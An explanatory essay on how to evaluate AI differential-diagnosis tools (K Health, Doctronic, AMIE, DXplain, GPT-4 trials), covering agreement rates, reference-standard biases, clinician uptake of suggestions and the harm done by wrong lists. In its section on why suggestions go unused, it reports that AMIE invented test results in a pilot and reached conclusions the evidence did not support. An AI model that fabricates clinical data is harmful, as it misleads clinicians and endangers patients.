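Hayat and colleagues, who all own equity in Doctronic, write that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", and they recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI note. Yet Doctronic claims "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians" in its blog post *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*. The 99% comes from GPT-4, which was instructed to treat two plans as consistent if they agreed on the final treatment, even if only one ordered a test to confirm the diagnosis.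 That test may be the most important part of the plan when the diagnosis is dangerous.

The study's evidence about safety is that clinicians who had the note seldom reached conclusions very different from those in it. A check using GPT-4 also found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments in the 500 notes. But a condition that both the software and the clinician missed would have been counted as agreement.

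### Mistakes that the list and the clinician share

Suppose 1,000 patients have a cough, and five of them have a pulmonary embolism. For those five, the software lists bronchitis and leaves out the embolism, and their clinicians also record bronchitis. If the software and clinicians agree on 850 of the 1,000 patients, those five count as matches, so missing every case of the dangerous diagnosis doesn't lower the 85% agreement rate.

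If the clinicians had caught all five, agreement would have *fallen* to 84.5%. Better care would have made the software look slightly worse.

When the clinician and the software make different mistakes, their agreement can understate the software's accuracy. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error, so even a clinician who has never seen the list is an imperfect standard. Suppose the software's first diagnosis is right in 80% of cases and the clinician's in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 72% of cases. If they never give the same wrong diagnosis, they will also agree in 72% of cases, eight points below the software's accuracy.

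According to Kohn and colleagues, an imperfect standard generally makes a test look worse than it is when the two go wrong independently, and better than it is when they tend to go wrong on the same patients. Shared mistakes are likely if the clinician has read the list. They are also likely if the software and the person checking it have the same incomplete information, which can happen even with a blinded panel.

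### K Health's blinded panel

Zeltzer and colleagues had three other clinicians adjudicate a random sample of 220 visits because the treating clinicians might have followed the list too closely. Each adjudicator read the software's interview with the patient and chose the most probable diagnosis. None saw the list, the treating clinician's diagnosis or the conversation between clinician and patient.

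| Adjudicators | Cases | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis first on the list | Same as the treating clinician's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 128 | 128 (100%) | 97 (75.8%) | 95 (74.2%) |
| Two of three agreed | 73 | 73 (100%) | 32 (43.8%) | 42 (57.5%) |
| Any majority | 201 | 201 (100%) | 129 (64.2%) | 137 (68.2%) |

The 100% figure leaves out the 19 cases in which all three adjudicators chose different diagnoses, which were presumably among the hardest. If all 19 counted as misses, the figure would be 91.4%. Individually, the adjudicators chose a listed diagnosis in 82.3%, 90% and 85% of the 220 cases. Together they made about 94 choices that were not on the list, and no two of them chose the same unlisted diagnosis for the same case.

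Zeltzer and colleagues also use the panel to argue that clinicians did not rely on the software too much. The treating clinicians, who could see the list, chose a diagnosis on it in 84.1% of these visits, compared with an average of 85.7% for the adjudicators, who couldn't see it. If the adjudicators' rate is a fair estimate of A, s is about zero.

That is a reasonable argument, and it counts against the crudest form of over-reliance, in which clinicians pick diagnoses from the list that nobody else would consider. But the adjudicators' rate is probably too high to use as A. They had only the information that the software had collected, so they were likely to reach similar conclusions. The treating clinicians had also talked to the patient. Some will have heard about a swollen calf or a sick daughter, and without the list their diagnoses would have differed from it more often than the adjudicators'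 did. If their unassisted agreement would have been 75%, an s of 36% would produce the same 84.1%, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

Breda and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own panel, which read transcripts of SymptomAI's interviews. They note that clinicians who had conducted the interviews themselves might have asked for different information. Their results suggest that this limit may matter more when clinicians are unsure of their diagnoses. The software and the panel's clinicians did about equally well on cases where the clinicians felt confident in their own lists, but the software did better where they felt unsure. This could be because the software copes well with limited information, or because clinicians are at a disadvantage when reading someone else's interview, particularly one with few facts.

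In about 35 of the 220 K Health visits, the treating clinician recorded a diagnosis that was not on the list. The panel can have lacked a majority in at most 19 of those, so in at least 16 visits it backed a listed diagnosis that the clinician had passed over. Those clinicians may have missed something, or they may have learned something in the conversation that the panel never saw. There was no follow-up to show which.

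Because the adjudicators were told to choose the most probable diagnosis, their answers also left out conditions that were less likely but dangerous. An adjudicator who thought there was a 5% chance of a pulmonary embolism would still have answered "bronchitis". The list can therefore include the majority diagnosis every time and still omit conditions that the adjudicators would have wanted to rule out. The panel would have been a much better test of safety if each adjudicator had also named the most dangerous condition that still needed to be ruled out.

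### How much zero misses can prove

Even with zero misses in 201 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which sets an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate of something that has not happened in n independent cases.

The rule gives the highest miss rate at which seeing no misses would still be plausible. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chance below 5% usually counts as implausible, and setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

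For K Health, 3/201 is about 1.5%, so the data are compatible with the list missing the majority diagnosis in up to one visit in 67. If the 201 cases were typical, that rate would mean up to about 1,500 patients over the study's 102,059 visits in four months. Doctronic had no inventions in 500 notes, so by the same rule its true rate could be as high as 0.6% (Hayat and colleagues give 0.7%).

The limit is much looser for dangerous diagnoses, because n is then only the number of patients who had one. If such conditions occur in 5 of every 1,000 visits, a sample of 220 visits should contain about one. If the list included that patient's diagnosis, this would be almost no evidence that it would include the next patient's.

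To show that a list misses fewer than 5% of dangerous diagnoses, a study needs about 60 patients who have one, with no misses among them. If 5 in every 1,000 visits involve such a patient, that takes 12,000 visits. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 patients and 60,000 visits. K Health had enough visits, but nearly all of them lacked an independent diagnosis, and the panel that did have independent diagnoses covered far too few visits. An easier approach is to collect patients who turned out to have a dangerous condition and check what the software listed for them at their first visit.

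### Chart review after eight weeks

The AMIE study in Boston included follow-up, which the K Health and Doctronic studies lacked. Three internists reviewed the charts without seeing AMIE's output, and they could draw on later test results, scans and specialists' notes. AMIE's list was right in 90% of cases when compared with the internists' final diagnoses.

Many diagnostic mistakes become apparent within eight weeks. If a clinician wrote "bronchitis" and the patient came back with pneumonia, the internists could correct the diagnosis before comparing it with the list.

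A diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 cases. In the other 52 it was presumptive, and for 35 of those patients no specialist had been involved either, so their "final" diagnosis was the treating clinician's diagnosis at the visit. Brodeur and colleagues point out that urgent-care complaints often clear up by themselves, and they accept that presumptive diagnoses are a weaker standard.

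The treating clinicians had also been sent AMIE's list before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the material. In the other 44, they answered 57% of the time that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The internists who set the final diagnosis were blinded to AMIE, but they read charts written by clinicians who had been sent its list.

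Kohn and colleagues describe a heart failure study with this flaw. The two cardiologists who made the final diagnosis did not know the result of the blood test the study was evaluating, but they saw each patient's chest X-ray. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to Kohn and colleagues, this showed only that the cardiologists had given heart size a lot of weight.

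AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the presumptive diagnoses than for those confirmed by a test. The difference was not statistically significant, and it could reflect either incorporation bias or a tendency for untested conditions to be simpler. Still, mixing two kinds of reference standard is a known warning sign. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research methods, reports that studies using two or more reference standards gave odds ratios (a summary measure of accuracy) averaging 60% higher than studies using only one. That average can't be used to correct AMIE's figure, but it is a reason to ask for a separate result for the 46 test-confirmed cases.

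Some smaller points also affect how far to trust the 90%. Two of the three internists who had set the final diagnoses later judged whether AMIE's lists matched them, so the judges of near misses were not independent. One of these two was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study, which Google's parent company funded. Halfway through, after 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 90% combines results from two models, both since superseded.

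The study's clearest safety result is that none of the 100 completed chats, each watched live by a physician, had to be stopped under the study's rules. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

The study provides much less evidence about dangerous diagnoses. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. AMIE did not send any of the patients to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues say that its ability to handle a patient who needs emergency care in real life remains unstudied. A list that performs well on these patients may still omit a pulmonary embolism when a patient has one.

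Google has since begun a nationwide randomized study with the telehealth provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing. It would supply the missing comparison if it included a control group in which AMIE produced lists for the patients but the researchers hid them from the clinicians. The researchers could then measure A directly.

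### Tests and autopsies

Even a definitive test may not avoid these problems, because doctors order tests for the conditions they suspect, and the list can affect what they suspect. An X-ray can show a pneumonia whether or not anyone suspected it, and a scan of the lung arteries can settle whether there is a clot, but only if a doctor orders the test.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia and the software lists it for 12 of them. Their clinicians see "pneumonia" and order X-rays, which confirm all 12 cases. Only two of the other eight patients get an X-ray, which confirms pneumonia in both. A study that counts only confirmed cases will report that the software listed 12 of 14 pneumonias, or 86%, when it actually listed 12 of 20, or 60%.

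Kohn and colleagues call this partial verification bias, and their most extreme example is a study of appendicitis in 1,366 children, all of whom had had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen was present in 96% of the children who had appendicitis and 95% of those who didn't, which makes it look useless as a sign. But children without that pain would rarely have had surgery, so the study left out nearly all the patients needed to measure the sign's value.

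One remedy is to test some patients and follow the rest to see whether they become ill. This works well for a condition that gets worse without treatment. But if a mild pneumonia clears up by itself, follow-up will suggest that the patient never had it, and a list that left it out will look correct. This problem is called differential verification bias, and studies are most exposed to it when the list determines which patients are tested and which are only followed.

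Autopsy can reveal conditions that nobody suspected in life, but only in patients who died and whose families and doctors wanted an examination. That makes it a poor standard for primary care, where most missed diagnoses are not fatal. Many ordinary diagnoses, such as tension headache, have no definitive test.

No single standard works for every condition on a list. For common, mild conditions, the diagnosis of a clinician who hasn't seen the list is easy to obtain and probably good enough. For dangerous conditions, researchers should name a few in advance and check every patient's later records for them, including hospital admissions and deaths, whether or not the software listed them.

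## Measuring whether clinicians take up correct suggestions

Researchers can test whether an AI's list changes a clinician's mind by asking for a diagnosis before and after the clinician sees the list. If a patient with a cough has pneumonia and the clinician switches from "bronchitis" to "pneumonia", the case counts as wrong to right. The other possible results are right to wrong, right both times and wrong both times.

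### Gains and losses

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reports the largest of the older experiments, which ran from 1995 to 1998. The researchers recruited 216 people at three American universities, split equally among faculty physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and fourth-year medical students. Each participant took 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, and listed up to six possible diagnoses before and after using one of two diagnostic programs, Iliad or QMR. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was anywhere on the participant's own list. The researchers lost one participant's data, leaving 1,935 pairs of answers.

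| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Wrong before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 45.4%, a net gain of 5.9 percentage points, or 115 cases. But participants switched between a right and a wrong diagnosis in 349 cases, losing about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. Software that led to 115 gains and no losses would have had the same net result and been much safer.

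The table also helps to predict what happens when clinicians are better to begin with. Let B be the share of cases they get right unaided, g the share of wrong answers that become right, and l the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

net gain = (1 − B)g − Bl.

In this experiment g was 19.8% (232 of 1,171) and l was 15.3% (117 of 764). At these rates, the net gain falls to zero when clinicians are initially right in 56% of cases. If they were initially right in 80%, their accuracy would fall by about 8 percentage points. The rates would change with easier cases, because few clinicians would abandon a diagnosis of an obvious bladder infection as readily as a guess at a rare disease. Even so, a gain on difficult cases is poor evidence that accuracy would improve in a clinic where most diagnoses are easy.

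The results by experience support the same conclusion. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) restates the results for the physicians alone, whose accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 50.8%. The students' accuracy must therefore have risen from roughly a quarter to a third.

Friedman and colleagues called the 117 losses "negative consultations". The software may have misled those participants, or they may have misread a list that contained the correct diagnosis. The table doesn't record what the software displayed, so we can't tell from it which happened.

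### When the correct diagnosis heads the list

One way to fill that gap is to show clinicians only correct lists. In *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2012) showed 20 first-year residents at Massachusetts General Hospital three real cases: an ovarian cancer, a colon cancer and an appendicitis. Each resident named a most likely diagnosis and up to two others, looked at DXplain's list of 15 to 20 diseases, and answered again. DXplain listed the actual diagnosis first in all three cases.

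The uptake rate is the share of clinicians lacking the correct diagnosis who adopted it after seeing it on the list. Of the 17 residents who had missed ovarian cancer, 13 added it, an uptake rate of 76%. The other four left it out although it was the first item they saw. All five residents who had missed appendicitis added it. Four residents added colon cancer, but the published figures don't include the number who still omitted it.

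Only six of the 20 residents moved ovarian cancer into first place. Ranking it lower may have been sensible, since the patient's urinary frequency, bloating and abdominal discomfort usually have more ordinary causes. However, 13 residents added an appropriate test, scan or referral that they had not listed before. For a dangerous diagnosis, adding such a step is a better measure of uptake than ranking the diagnosis first.

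These results are close to the best that could be expected from DXplain. Feldman and colleagues worked for its developer and picked cases on which it did well, and 55 of the 75 residents they invited did not complete the study. Feldman and colleagues also note that more experienced clinicians would probably benefit less. A resident could have got a perfect score by copying the first item on DXplain's list without reading the case.

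Real lists often have the correct diagnosis further down. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) studied 70 internal medicine residents who had received two to four hours of training on QMR, followed by two months of access to it. Each resident diagnosed four difficult written cases, then used QMR however they liked and revised their diagnoses. They saved the last QMR screen they viewed, so the researchers knew what each resident had seen. Eight screens went missing, leaving 272 cases.

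The residents anchored strongly on their own first diagnoses. Changes in their answers were related to whether QMR displayed the correct diagnosis among its first ten.

The residents chose which findings to enter, and those who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. A resident who suspects a heart infection will probably enter the murmur and the enlarged spleen, and QMR will rank that diagnosis high, while a colleague who suspects flu may enter only the fever. QMR then gives the most help to the doctor who needs it least. Because a high position on the list is partly a sign that the doctor was already on the right track, it doesn't follow that moving a diagnosis up the list has a large effect by itself.

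Researchers would have to randomize position to isolate its effect. Kostopoulou and colleagues shuffled their list for each doctor because they were concerned that doctors might ignore diagnoses near the bottom, but they did not report uptake by position. The 2003 result is also of limited use for current products, because all five items on a short list would fall within the top ten. It is still unclear whether clinicians read the fifth item as carefully as the first.

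Irrelevant suggestions may do less harm than expected. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) reports an earlier experiment with 108 physicians. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the software displayed it, and could use it even when it appeared among irrelevant suggestions.

### What a second look does without the list

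None of these four American experiments had a control group, so some of the changes might have happened without the list. A doctor who reads a case again may notice something she missed, or fill the empty lines on her answer sheet with more possibilities. To allow for this, a control group should answer twice without seeing the list. The effect of the list is then the net gain in the group that saw it minus the net gain in the control group.

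The trial in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* had such a comparison. Google researchers gave 20 American internists 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. The software was an early version of AMIE, built on PaLM 2, a 2023 model much older than the Gemini models in the Boston study. Two doctors with similar experience read each case, and each wrote an unassisted list of three to ten diagnoses. One, chosen at random, then revised their list with AMIE, while the other revised theirs with internet search and ordinary medical references.

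The paper gives the number of changes in each direction and the final accuracy, and the rest of this table follows by arithmetic.

| Correct diagnosis on the doctor's list | With AMIE | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 83 | 97 |
| Only after (wrong to right) | 73 | 37 |
| Only before (right to wrong) | 11 | 12 |
| Neither | 135 | 156 |
| Accuracy before | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy after | 51.7% | 44.4% |
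| Net gain | 20.5 points | 8.3 points |

Without the search group, AMIE would have got credit for the whole 20.5 points. Doctors who never saw its suggestions gained 8.3, which is more than the entire net gain with Iliad and QMR. (They had search engines, so this was more than a second look.)

AMIE's advantage over search is about 12 points when measured by improvement and about 7 when measured by final accuracy, because the AMIE group happened to start 5 points lower. The abstract compares the AMIE group's final accuracy of 51.7% with 36.1% for clinicians "without its assistance", but 36.1% was the search group's starting accuracy.

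The low number of losses is encouraging, though the rules probably helped. The doctors could list up to ten diagnoses and had already listed a median of six, so they could add AMIE's ideas without deleting their own. The median rose to eight with AMIE and to seven with search.

Much of the benefit disappears when only the doctor's first diagnosis counts. That diagnosis was correct in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. AMIE helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their lists but hardly helped them rank it first. This is still valuable if they test for everything on the list, but much less so if they treat only the first item.

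The published figures don't show how many correct suggestions the doctors passed over. AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, and doctors using it finished with 156, so they lacked it in at least 21 cases where AMIE could have supplied it. The doctors were wrong at first in 208 cases, and AMIE could have been right in anywhere from 83 to 177 of those, depending on how often AMIE and the doctors were right about the same patients. If all 73 gains came from AMIE, and the doctors saw the same lists it produced on its own, they took up between 41% and 88% of its correct suggestions in those cases. An extra column recording whether the correct diagnosis had appeared on the screen would have given the actual rate.

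Doctors did not necessarily make the best use of AMIE in the areas they knew least about. On the 33 paediatric cases, which were outside the internists' specialty, AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 45.5%. Doctors using AMIE listed it in 30.3%, and those using search in 33.3%. With so few cases, this could easily be due to chance.

Another trial compared the list with no help. Kostopoulou and colleagues had 297 British GPs diagnose nine simulated patients. GPs who never saw a list were right in 63% of cases. Another group gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of conditions they had not yet ruled out and could change their answer. They were right in 65% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

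### When the model outscores its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested a general chatbot. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The cases came from the set that researchers used to test QMR, Iliad and DXplain in 1994. These cases were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

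Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers wrote the prompt.

The trial recorded only final answers, so there is no before-and-after table. The 2-point difference could have arisen because GPT-4 rarely changed anyone's mind, or because it produced many gains and nearly as many losses. The 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the interval is compatible with some benefit or some harm. It also describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points in managing patients rather than diagnosing them.

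A trial in Pakistan had a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only (an adjusted difference of 27.5 points). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it. All 60 physicians took a course on AI, including the uses and limits of language models, before the researchers randomly assigned them to the two groups, and 58 completed the study between December 2024 and May 2025. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trial.

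Both groups in the Pakistani trial received the training, so the trial shows how much the model helped trained physicians, but not how much the training contributed. Its control group also scored far lower than the American trial's, which left more room for improvement. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, each with and without the model.

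A rough way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the distance between the unaided doctor and the model the assisted doctor covered:

share of gap closed = (doctor with model − doctor without) / (model alone − doctor without).

| Trial and measure | Doctor without model | Doctor with model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, correct diagnosis in first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
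| AMIE, correct diagnosis first | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 18% |
| GPT-4, United States, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 12% |
| GPT-4o, Pakistan, reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | About 70% |

The American figure is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the assisted doctors' gain by itself ranges from a loss to a gain of half the gap. The figure could also exceed 100%, because a doctor who kept her own correct ideas and added the model's would do better than either the model or a doctor working alone.

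The AMIE trial was randomized and found a benefit from AI assistance. The Pakistani trial, which LUMS says has appeared in *Nature Health*, was also randomized. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, therefore wrongly calls the American study the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and is too pessimistic in concluding that AI assistance did not improve performance on such tasks.

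### Emergency records

In April 2026 *Science* published a study comparing physicians with OpenAI's o1 series of models. Five of its six experiments used written vignettes and material from earlier studies. The sixth used the electronic records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), the researchers tested the model on what was in the record at triage, at the end of the emergency visit and after admission.

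The model outperformed the physicians overall. On the emergency records, it did well both at triage and at the end of the visit, but its lead over the physicians narrowed as more information came in. If this pattern holds in practice, a list is most useful early in the visit, when the record contains little information.

The physicians and the model worked separately, so the study did not measure whether physicians would take up the model's correct suggestions. Peter Brodeur, a co-author, told DHI that the next step was to find out whether physicians make better decisions with such models than with conventional resources.

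The study does suggest that the older trials are quickly going out of date. In its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 published hospital cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Newer models have since replaced o1 as well. A better model gives clinicians more correct suggestions to take up, but they won't necessarily take up a larger share of them.

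### Why correct suggestions go unused

Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their trial did not know how to question the chatbot. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training, and a third of those with access to GPT-4 had used ChatGPT at most once. Physicians who used ChatGPT more than monthly gained 5 points from it and less frequent users gained nothing, but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* followed up with a version of GPT-4 designed for working with clinicians.

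Poor prompting can't fully explain why clinicians don't take up correct suggestions. The residents who saw DXplain's list typed nothing into it, and four of them still left out ovarian cancer, its top diagnosis. The doctors using AMIE had a ready-made opening question. When a list is built from the patient's own answers, as at K Health, the clinician writes no prompt, so training in prompting would not help.

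Anchoring on one's own idea has better support. It appeared in the 2003 QMR experiment, and doctors mentioned it when Google researchers interviewed them after the AMIE trial. The researchers add that their study design may have made it worse, since writing down a diagnosis can commit a doctor to it. Asking for a first answer may therefore reduce the uptake that a before-and-after table is meant to measure. One remedy is to add a group that sees the list without answering first, and compare its final answers with those of the other doctors.

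The American GPT-4 trial can't show anchoring, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they opened the chatbot. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not establish overconfidence as the cause of its result, although that is a popular explanation.

Some doctors may have had good reasons to reject AMIE's suggestions. Its list lacked the correct diagnosis in 41% of cases. One doctor said that on complex cases it drew conclusions from isolated symptoms and failed to consider the patient as a whole, and several said that their follow-up questions could lead it to conclusions the evidence didn't support. In a pilot, it sometimes invented test results when doctors asked for ones that were not in the case. A doctor who has seen this will be cautious about the next suggestion, even if it is correct.

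To judge whether this caution is warranted, doctors need to know how accurate the software is compared with themselves. AMIE's first suggestion was right in only 29% of cases, but the doctors' own unassisted first diagnosis was right in 16%. The doctors had no way of knowing either figure. o1-preview did much better on similar puzzles, so a doctor as sceptical of it as AMIE's users were of AMIE would reject correct suggestions more often.

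The scoring also explains some of the apparent gap between models and their users. Goh and colleagues awarded points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps. The final diagnosis was worth two points, about a tenth of the total. GPT-4 can write out every argument for and against in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave some out, so its lead doesn't measure how many correct diagnoses physicians ignored. For the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times higher odds of being at least partly right than those without it (interval 0.9 to 4.0). That could be a worthwhile benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

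Researchers could separate most of these explanations by saving what appeared on the screen in each case. If the correct diagnosis never appeared, the problem was the prompt or the model. If it appeared and the clinician passed over it, the cause could be anchoring or distrust. To tell those apart, researchers would also need to show some deliberately wrong lists. A clinician with well-founded distrust will reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones, while one anchored on her first idea will reject both about equally.

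## Testing what clinicians do when the list is wrong

When every list is correct, as in the DXplain experiment, a clinician who copies the first item looks as good as one who checks each suggestion against the case. Researchers have to include lists that omit the correct diagnosis to tell the two apart.

The software's accuracy figure can't replace a test of how clinicians respond to wrong lists. Suppose two products each leave pneumonia off the top-five list for 10% of patients who have it. Clinicians using the first product order X-rays for those patients anyway, while clinicians using the second diagnose bronchitis. Both products have the same top-five accuracy for pneumonia, but the second does more harm.

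### Building a wrong list

The easiest way to get wrong lists is to run the software on stored cases with confirmed diagnoses and keep the cases it misses. These errors are realistic, but cases that are hard for the software are often hard for doctors too. A low score by doctors on these cases is therefore weak evidence that the lists misled them, unless another group of doctors has diagnosed the same cases without a list.

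The alternative is to plant errors, for example by replacing "pneumonia" on the coughing woman's list with another plausible condition. Some clinicians then see her case with the correct list, some with the altered one and some with none, so the case is equally difficult for all three groups. But the result depends on how easy the planted error is to spot, because clinicians look careful when it is obvious and gullible when it is unusually subtle. Copying mistakes that the software has made on similar patients is a reasonable compromise.

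Good software makes few mistakes, so a test that shows wrong output only as often as it occurs in practice has to be very large. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the software was wrong in only 120 of them. Most researchers instead show wrong output far more often than it occurs in practice. They can correct for this afterwards, but participants who notice that half the lists are bad may become more careful than they would be at work. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, the first 10 suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

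### Eight right lists and eight wrong ones

Half the lists were wrong in the randomized trial where seeing the list raised by 15 points the share of physicians' diagnoses that matched it. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital (five interns, eight residents and nine attending physicians). Each physician read 16 vignettes, with two minutes per case to read it and write up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also saw the software's list of ten. An answer counted as right if any of the physician's diagnoses was correct.

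The vignettes came from real patients who had typed their histories into an automated interview system in 2019 or 2020 and were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. Harada and colleagues chose eight patients whose diagnosis was on the software's list and eight whose diagnosis was not. Serious omissions included pneumonia in a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough, and a collapsed lung in a 30-year-old woman with chest pain.

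| Vignettes | With list | Without list | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed (8) | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11.4 points | 0.10 |
| Correct diagnosis not listed (8) | 30.7% | 38.6% | −7.9 points | 0.34 |
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% | +1.1 points | 0.91 |

Overall, the list appeared to make no difference. In the other two rows, it appeared to help when it was right and do harm when it was wrong, with the effects nearly cancelling out, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each percentage is based on 88 answers from 11 physicians, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of a wrong list runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 6. Reliably detecting a loss of 8 points would take about 560 answers per group on the wrong-list vignettes alone.

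The abstract reports that having the correct diagnosis on the list had "the greatest positive effect" on accuracy, with an odds ratio of 7.68. This is misleading because the vignettes with wrong lists were also harder. Physicians who never saw a list were right on 73% of the vignettes for which the software was right and on 39% of the others, so most of the difference was present even without the list.

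Harada and colleagues also counted omission errors, in which physicians who had the list missed a correct diagnosis that was on it. These occurred in 14 of the 88 answers for which the correct diagnosis was listed (15.9%). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses in 24 of 88 answers (27.3%), so the list reduced these misses.

Commission errors, counted only when every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the list, occurred in 26 of the 176 answers (14.8%). Some of these physicians would have thought of the same wrong diagnoses unaided, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the control group. The follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, partly fills this gap. On the wrong-list vignettes, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians with the list matched one of its items, about 15 percentage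 points more than for physicians without it. Across all the vignettes, the list increased matches most for third diagnoses (by 18.6 points) and least for first diagnoses (by 10.2 points). A wrong third diagnosis may lead only to an unnecessary test, but because physicians could write only three diagnoses, it may also have taken the place of the correct one.

Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of answers and attending physicians in 9.4%. Most interns said they read the list before thinking of their own diagnoses, while most of the others said they thought of their own first. Only three interns had the list, so the trial can't show whether inexperience, the order of reading or chance explains the difference.

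### How often the list has to be right

A clinic's lists will not be wrong exactly half the time, so a buyer needs to recalculate the overall effect for the clinic's own error rate. Let q be the share of patients whose diagnosis is on the list, G the gain in accuracy when it is there, and H the loss when it isn't. Then

net change = qG − (1 − q)H.

This is zero when q = H / (G + H). With the trial's point estimates, the break-even share is 7.9 / (11.4 + 7.9), or 41%, above which the list helps on balance.

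That calculation gives equal weight to a patient whose diagnosis the list changes from right to wrong and one whose diagnosis it changes from wrong to right. A clinic may give the harmful change more weight, for example because the doctor would have been right without the software. If one harmful change counts as much as w helpful ones, the break-even share becomes wH / (G + wH). With w = 3, it is 23.7 / (11.4 + 23.7), or 68%.

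The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports 64 correct answers for the control group on the right-list vignettes, but subtracting the group's 34 correct answers on the wrong-list vignettes from its total of 99 leaves 65. Using 65 changes the break-even shares to 44% and 70%.

The calculation also assumes that the point estimates are correct, which is the most doubtful of its several assumptions. The trial can't rule out that wrong lists do no harm, which would make the break-even share zero, or that right lists don't help, which would make it 100%.

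It also assumes that G and H stay the same as q changes. But doctors who know that a list is usually right may follow it more readily, which would raise both. H also depends on how often doctors would have been right alone. Doctors without the list were right on only 39% of the wrong-list vignettes, so a wrong list could lower their accuracy by at most 39 percentage points. If the software in another clinic fails on cases that doctors usually get right, wrong lists could do much more damage there.

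The length of the list matters too. Of the eight correct diagnoses on the lists of ten, four ranked first and one each ranked fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth. If the software had shown only five items, its lists would have included the correct diagnosis for 6 of the 16 vignettes (38%), slightly below the break-even share. This comparison assumes that doctors would have responded to the shorter lists in the same way.

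As a rough illustration, K Health's on-list rate is well above both thresholds for eye discharge (98.0%), between them for rash (49.3%), and below both for mouth sores (21.0%). These are agreement rates, so the true shares may differ. Still, a clinic could reasonably show the list for some symptoms and withhold it for others.

A single weight w is too simple for dangerous diagnoses. Missing a pulmonary embolism is much worse than missing a cold, but finding one is also worth much more. The clinic should run the calculation separately for each dangerous condition, with its own G and H, instead of choosing a large w for everything.

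### Accepting and rejecting a suggestion

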